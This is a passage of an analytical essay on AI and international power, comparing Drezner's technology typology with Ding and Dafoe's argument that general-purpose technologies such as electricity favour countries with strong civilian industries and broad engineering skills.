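Governments have treated AI as strategic tech mainly through their policies on chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. Congress also set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidize chip factories, and in 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. China started a third state fund for its chip industry in 2024, with about $47 billion. This financial support looks a lot like the support that European governments gave Airbus.

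State-backed champions are less common among American AI developers, because investors have been so willing to fund them. China's government is more involved. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces, with the Communist Party setting long-term strategy for private firms.

The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to lead in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they rely less on Washington and Beijing. Segal doubts that most of them can, but their worry about dependence is reasonable, because an AI company could cut off a weaker state's access to its models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Open-weight models offer some protection if the state has chips to run them.

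Export restrictions alone are weak evidence, since governments restrict sales of all four kinds of technology. Whether the restrictions work matters more. China's 15 percent share of computing power suggests that they may have helped keep the country behind in hardware, though it would probably have trailed anyway. They have not given American companies a long lead in models, as Moonshot's 64-day gap shows. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which would let a follower avoid some research costs. Chip restrictions do little to prevent it.

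### Prestige in other cells

The last row of the table covers a secret algorithm for managing battles. It counts as prestige tech under Drezner's definition because it has high fixed costs and no private market, but people can't admire a system they don't know about. Commercial AI falls outside the definition because it has an enormous private market, yet leading in it seems to impress people.

The Peace Research Center Prague's *Do military-technological advancements elevate international status of states?* summarizes two survey experiments in which Zakir Rzazade, a researcher at the center, tested this with 1,002 and 501 American respondents. Both were conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents gave higher status to countries they saw as leaders in AI development, and to countries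 with drones, hypersonic missiles, autonomous weapons or aircraft carriers.

Drones and carriers are in different cells of the grid, so prestige isn't confined to one cell. Drezner's label still makes sense if it refers to who pays. Governments had to pay for the Moon landings themselves, whereas AI companies would build their models even if nobody admired their country for it.

Rzazade also found that countries gained much more status from making a capability themselves than from buying it abroad, especially when the technology was new. This matches Barnhart's point that an achievement must be exclusive to bring prestige. It also gives governments a reason to pay for their own model even when they could download a better one for free. The grid's two features would not predict that choice. However, the evidence comes only from surveys of Americans, and foreign governments may be less impressed.

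## The objection that general-purpose technologies favor industrial leaders

In *Engines of Power* (preprint 2021, published 2023), Ding and Dafoe dispute the leveling effect. They cite Drezner and Horowitz for the view that general-purpose technologies (GPTs) spread quickly from leading countries to laggards, because private firms dominate them and fixed costs are fairly low, and that this narrows gaps in military strength. Ding and Dafoe reply that laggards don't inevitably catch up, because armed forces get the most out of a GPT when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. A GPT may therefore help the strongest militaries stay ahead.

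They use the economists' definition of a GPT, which requires both a wide range of users and a wide variety of uses. A screw has the range, since almost every industry uses screws, but not the variety, because it only fastens things. Much of a GPT's benefit also comes from changes in other technologies. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power.

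### How a GPT changes armed forces

Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces in many small ways rather than through one decisive weapon. Some of the effect is indirect, because the technology makes factories more productive, which lets them make more and better arms. They cite a study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, in which the political scientist Michael Beckley found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. They also expect the largest effects to take decades, since armed forces have to retrain people, reorganize units and wait for complementary inventions.

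Civilian industry matters because most uses of a general-purpose technology are civilian, and those uses attract the money and talent. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private employers paid equally skilled electricians roughly $100. The army also had to follow civilian technical standards. Until 1898 its coastal forts ran on direct current, although private industry was moving to alternating current. Keeping a separate system became so expensive that the army gradually gave it up.

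By contrast, a country can maintain nuclear weapons without nuclear expertise throughout its civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect weak civilian industry to hold back a country's armed forces more when a technology is general-purpose than when it is narrower.

### Electricity in Britain and Russia

*Engines of Power* draws its main evidence from the history of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Many people at the time expected electricity to produce superweapons, and an 1896 article predicted rays of destruction. Its actual military uses were searchlights, telephones, radio and the electric firing of guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", according to the preprint. A decade later, British radio intelligence was tracking German ships.

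These uses spread slowly even in the leading navies. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half the ships in its battle fleet could fire all their guns from a central position.

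The indirect effect is harder to measure. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War broke out and was building 30,000 a year by its end. Electricity made mass production easier, but the war also brought enormous orders, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to electricity.

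To test whether civilian industry matters, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Russia was a great power that many thought was growing stronger, but it had no leading electrical companies and imported key parts such as high-voltage transformers. By their calculation, its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia had more than three times as many people as Britain, so the gap in total production was smaller.

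The Russian armed forces tried hard to make up for this by training scientists, subsidizing domestic industry and testing new equipment. They succeeded in some areas, such as electric naval mines, which Japan sent a delegation to study in 1877. In 1904 they jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But these successes were isolated, and when the First World War cut off imports, Russian companies couldn't make the missing equipment.

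At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse code machines. The Russians also lacked the expertise to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans learned Russian marching orders. German forces captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe quote an American signals officer and a military historian who blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication".

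### Submarines as a comparison

Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to Britain in this area. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in all, and Russia's Bars-class submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917.

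This makes it less likely that Russian commanders were simply hostile to new technology, but it does less to rule out poverty as the explanation. A submarine fleet needs fairly few specialists, and a poor country can train them more easily than it can provide electricians for a whole army. General underdevelopment would therefore lead to the same pattern as a weak electrical industry. Comparing two rich countries with electrical industries of different strength would be a better test.

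The two technologies also overlap. The preprint notes that Russia depended on Germany for the diesel-electric engines in its submarines and ran into trouble when the war began. This supports the idea that a GPT affects many other technologies, but it makes submarines a less independent comparison.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Theirs shows convincingly that a major power can buy electrical equipment, and even pioneer some uses of it, without catching up in overall use, but it can't show how often this happens with general-purpose technologies.

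### Whether the two sides disagree

Drezner's claim is narrower than the one Ding and Dafoe attack. He wrote that general purpose tech has "a greater leveling effect than prestige tech", which doesn't mean every laggard will catch up. Horowitz's prediction was conditional too, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a note.

Their own claim is also conditional. A general-purpose technology strengthens the existing order if the leading military powers have the strongest civilian industries. If a challenger has the stronger industry, the same theory implies that the technology will help the challenger.

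Another difficulty is that Drezner and the economists mean different things by "general purpose", so a technology can pass one test and fail the other:

| Technology | Drezner's category | GPT in the economists' sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The Internet | General purpose tech | Yes, as part of computing |
| Drones | General purpose tech | Probably not |
| Electricity | Strategic tech, if power plants and grids count | Yes |
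| Civilian aircraft | Strategic tech | Not by Ding and Dafoe's test |
| Nuclear weapons | Prestige tech | No |

Electricity's place in the typology is inferred from Drezner's definitions. A fort could buy a single generator fairly cheaply, but supplying a country required power stations and transmission lines, whose cost per customer fell as more people connected. The economics of a national supply were therefore closer to those of aircraft than to those of drones.

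Drones probably fail the economists' test because most of their uses involve carrying a camera, a weapon or another load through the air. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft for a similar reason and point out that nobody speaks of an "-ization" for aircraft engines, as people do of electrification or computerization. But the boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars do count aircraft as a GPT. In an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2024), Ding suggested comparing how general two technologies are by asking which one transforms the other. His example was that AI is more general than electric vehicles because it will transform them but isn't being transformed by them. By the same test, AI is more general than drones.

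Electricity is therefore a poor test of Drezner's claims about general purpose tech. Comparing submarines with electricity comes closer to testing his typology, because submarines had almost no private market and electricity had a huge one. If a submarine fleet counts as expensive, it was prestige tech, and Russia did better with it than with a technology that private firms were eager to sell. Drezner's typology would suggest the opposite. If submarines count as cheap, their low fixed costs could explain Russia's success.

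### Getting a technology and using it well

The two sides also measure different things, as their different uses of "diffusion" suggest. Ding and Dafoe are mainly interested in how thoroughly a country uses a technology once it arrives, and they don't count an army that buys one generator as having adopted electricity. Ding said in a 2025 podcast for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, that the potential users of a general-purpose technology include nearly every sector of the economy.

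Both sides can therefore be right about the same technology, because it can reach other countries in a few years and then take decades to change how people work. Even rich countries differ in how quickly a technology spreads within them. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. The gaps in use that Fink and colleagues found between rich and poor countries fit the same pattern.

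Drezner could reply that he counts organizational and societal costs as fixed costs. If a country has to retrain its engineers and reorganize its army before it can benefit from electricity, then electricity has high fixed costs and the leveling prediction doesn't apply to it. This would resolve much of the dispute, but few GPTs would then count as general purpose tech in his typology, because a technology that transforms most of an economy nearly always requires retraining and reorganization. The prediction would still cover drones, but it would hardly apply to the uses of AI that demand the most change.

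### What Ding and Dafoe expect from AI

Ding and Dafoe published their article within months of ChatGPT's release, but had written most of the argument earlier. They think the debate pays too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and in the factories that supply the armed forces.

They also expect AI's main effects on military power to take longer than the ten to twenty years that several influential articles predicted. American industry took about four decades after the first practical generators to electrify on a large scale, and four decades from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s would be around the 2050s. A few early military uses of AI don't refute this, since the Royal Navy was firing guns electrically some forty years before the practice was widespread. But the date rests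 on an analogy with one technology, and the preprint mentions evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner.

Ding and Dafoe consider the number of engineers who can adapt general models to particular military tasks more important in determining who will benefit than having a few star researchers or the most advanced system. By this standard, a small country that can download and run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 still needs people who can fit AI into its logistics and intelligence work.

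AI may supply some of those skills. In the 2025 roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could therefore drive its own spread. Current models can already write much of the software needed to adapt them to a new task, whereas a generator couldn't train electricians. This should help countries with few engineers and could make the delay much shorter than it was for electricity. But it won't give them chips or remove the kind of resistance that slowed radio in the US Navy.

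### From armies to economies

Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* applies a similar argument to whole economies. Ding argues that a country overtakes its rivals over several decades, as it spreads a GPT through its economy, whereas the leading-sector explanation holds that this happens soon after the decisive inventions. The country that spreads a GPT best has what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", meaning schools and training systems that produce many ordinary engineers.

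*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, summarizes the historical cases. British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, as mechanization and the factory system spread. The United States overtook Britain by adopting technologies such as interchangeable parts and electrification across its economy. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States, which used computers in more parts of its economy.

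The Japanese case is especially useful because the leading-sector explanation predicts a change of leadership that didn't happen. David Kang, another participant in the roundtable, offers the simpler explanation that Japan's population was too small. Ding replies that Japan came close despite its size. In the early 1990s, its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, but it might still have overtaken the United States if its population had been larger.

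Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy because it has a broader base of software and AI engineers. He therefore predicts an advantage for the current leader, though the reason has little to do with who builds the best model.

### Drezner's review and Ding's reply

The roundtable on Ding's book appeared in *Asia Policy* in October 2025. Drezner's review praises Ding but doesn't mention the 2019 grid's four categories or defend the leveling effect, so the praise isn't a retraction of either. Drezner does accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. This is a notable concession, since Drezner had earlier said that great powers became hegemons through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", as quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation.

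He first complains that nobody can reliably identify a GPT in advance. If green technology turned out to have more uses than AI, countries might need different institutions to spread it. Ding answers that forecasts don't have to be perfect and points to work by Sergio Petralia, who counts the different classes of technology among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This count can show how widely inventors are applying a technology, but not whether ordinary firms will use it well. Drezner's grid has the same problem, as his placement of vaccines shows.

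Drezner also doubts that governments can act on the theory. If a change of leadership begins decades before anyone can see it, politicians have little incentive to prepare for it, and even the best strategy may fail because another country adopts the technology faster. Ding cites the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that also subsidizes American chip factories, as an example of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. Governments can also avoid doing harm, such as by not turning away Chinese students who would add to the number of American AI engineers. A theory can be true even if it is hard to use, so Ding is fair to add that a scholar's job is to explain how technology affects the rise of great powers, even if politicians find the answer inconvenient.

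The disagreement over politics is more fundamental. Drezner writes that Ding's book leaves out the choices and trade-offs involved in spreading a technology. Wei and Solingen make a related point about "political firewalls" and cite American efforts to block renewable energy. Ding agrees that the subject needs more research. He suggests that policies to spread a technology are hard to pass partly because their benefits go to many scattered groups, while support for a leading sector benefits a smaller group that is easier to organize. He also suggests that decentralized systems of science and education may respond better to new demands for skills. These ideas are plausible, but they don't explain why some countries build broad training systems and others don't.

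### AI and hegemonic leadership

In *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post from late 2025, Drezner noted that strategists widely see AI as the most significant general-purpose technology in decades. He wrote that the national economy best placed to develop and exploit it "might be poised for hegemonic leadership".

This remark sounds quite different from Drezner's earlier suggestion that AI might become a general-purpose technology and so narrow power gaps over time. But the remark is hedged and introduces a summary of Ding's book, so it may reflect Ding's argument as much as Drezner's own view. It is also compatible with the 2019 article if the leader's advantage is temporary, because Drezner expected every major innovation to strengthen its first users.

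The two predictions could both hold at the same time for different groups of countries. AI might help Brazil or Nigeria gain on Europe while the United States or China pulls ahead of everyone else. The predictions would conflict if one country used AI so much better than the rest that its lead kept growing even after they all had access to similar models.
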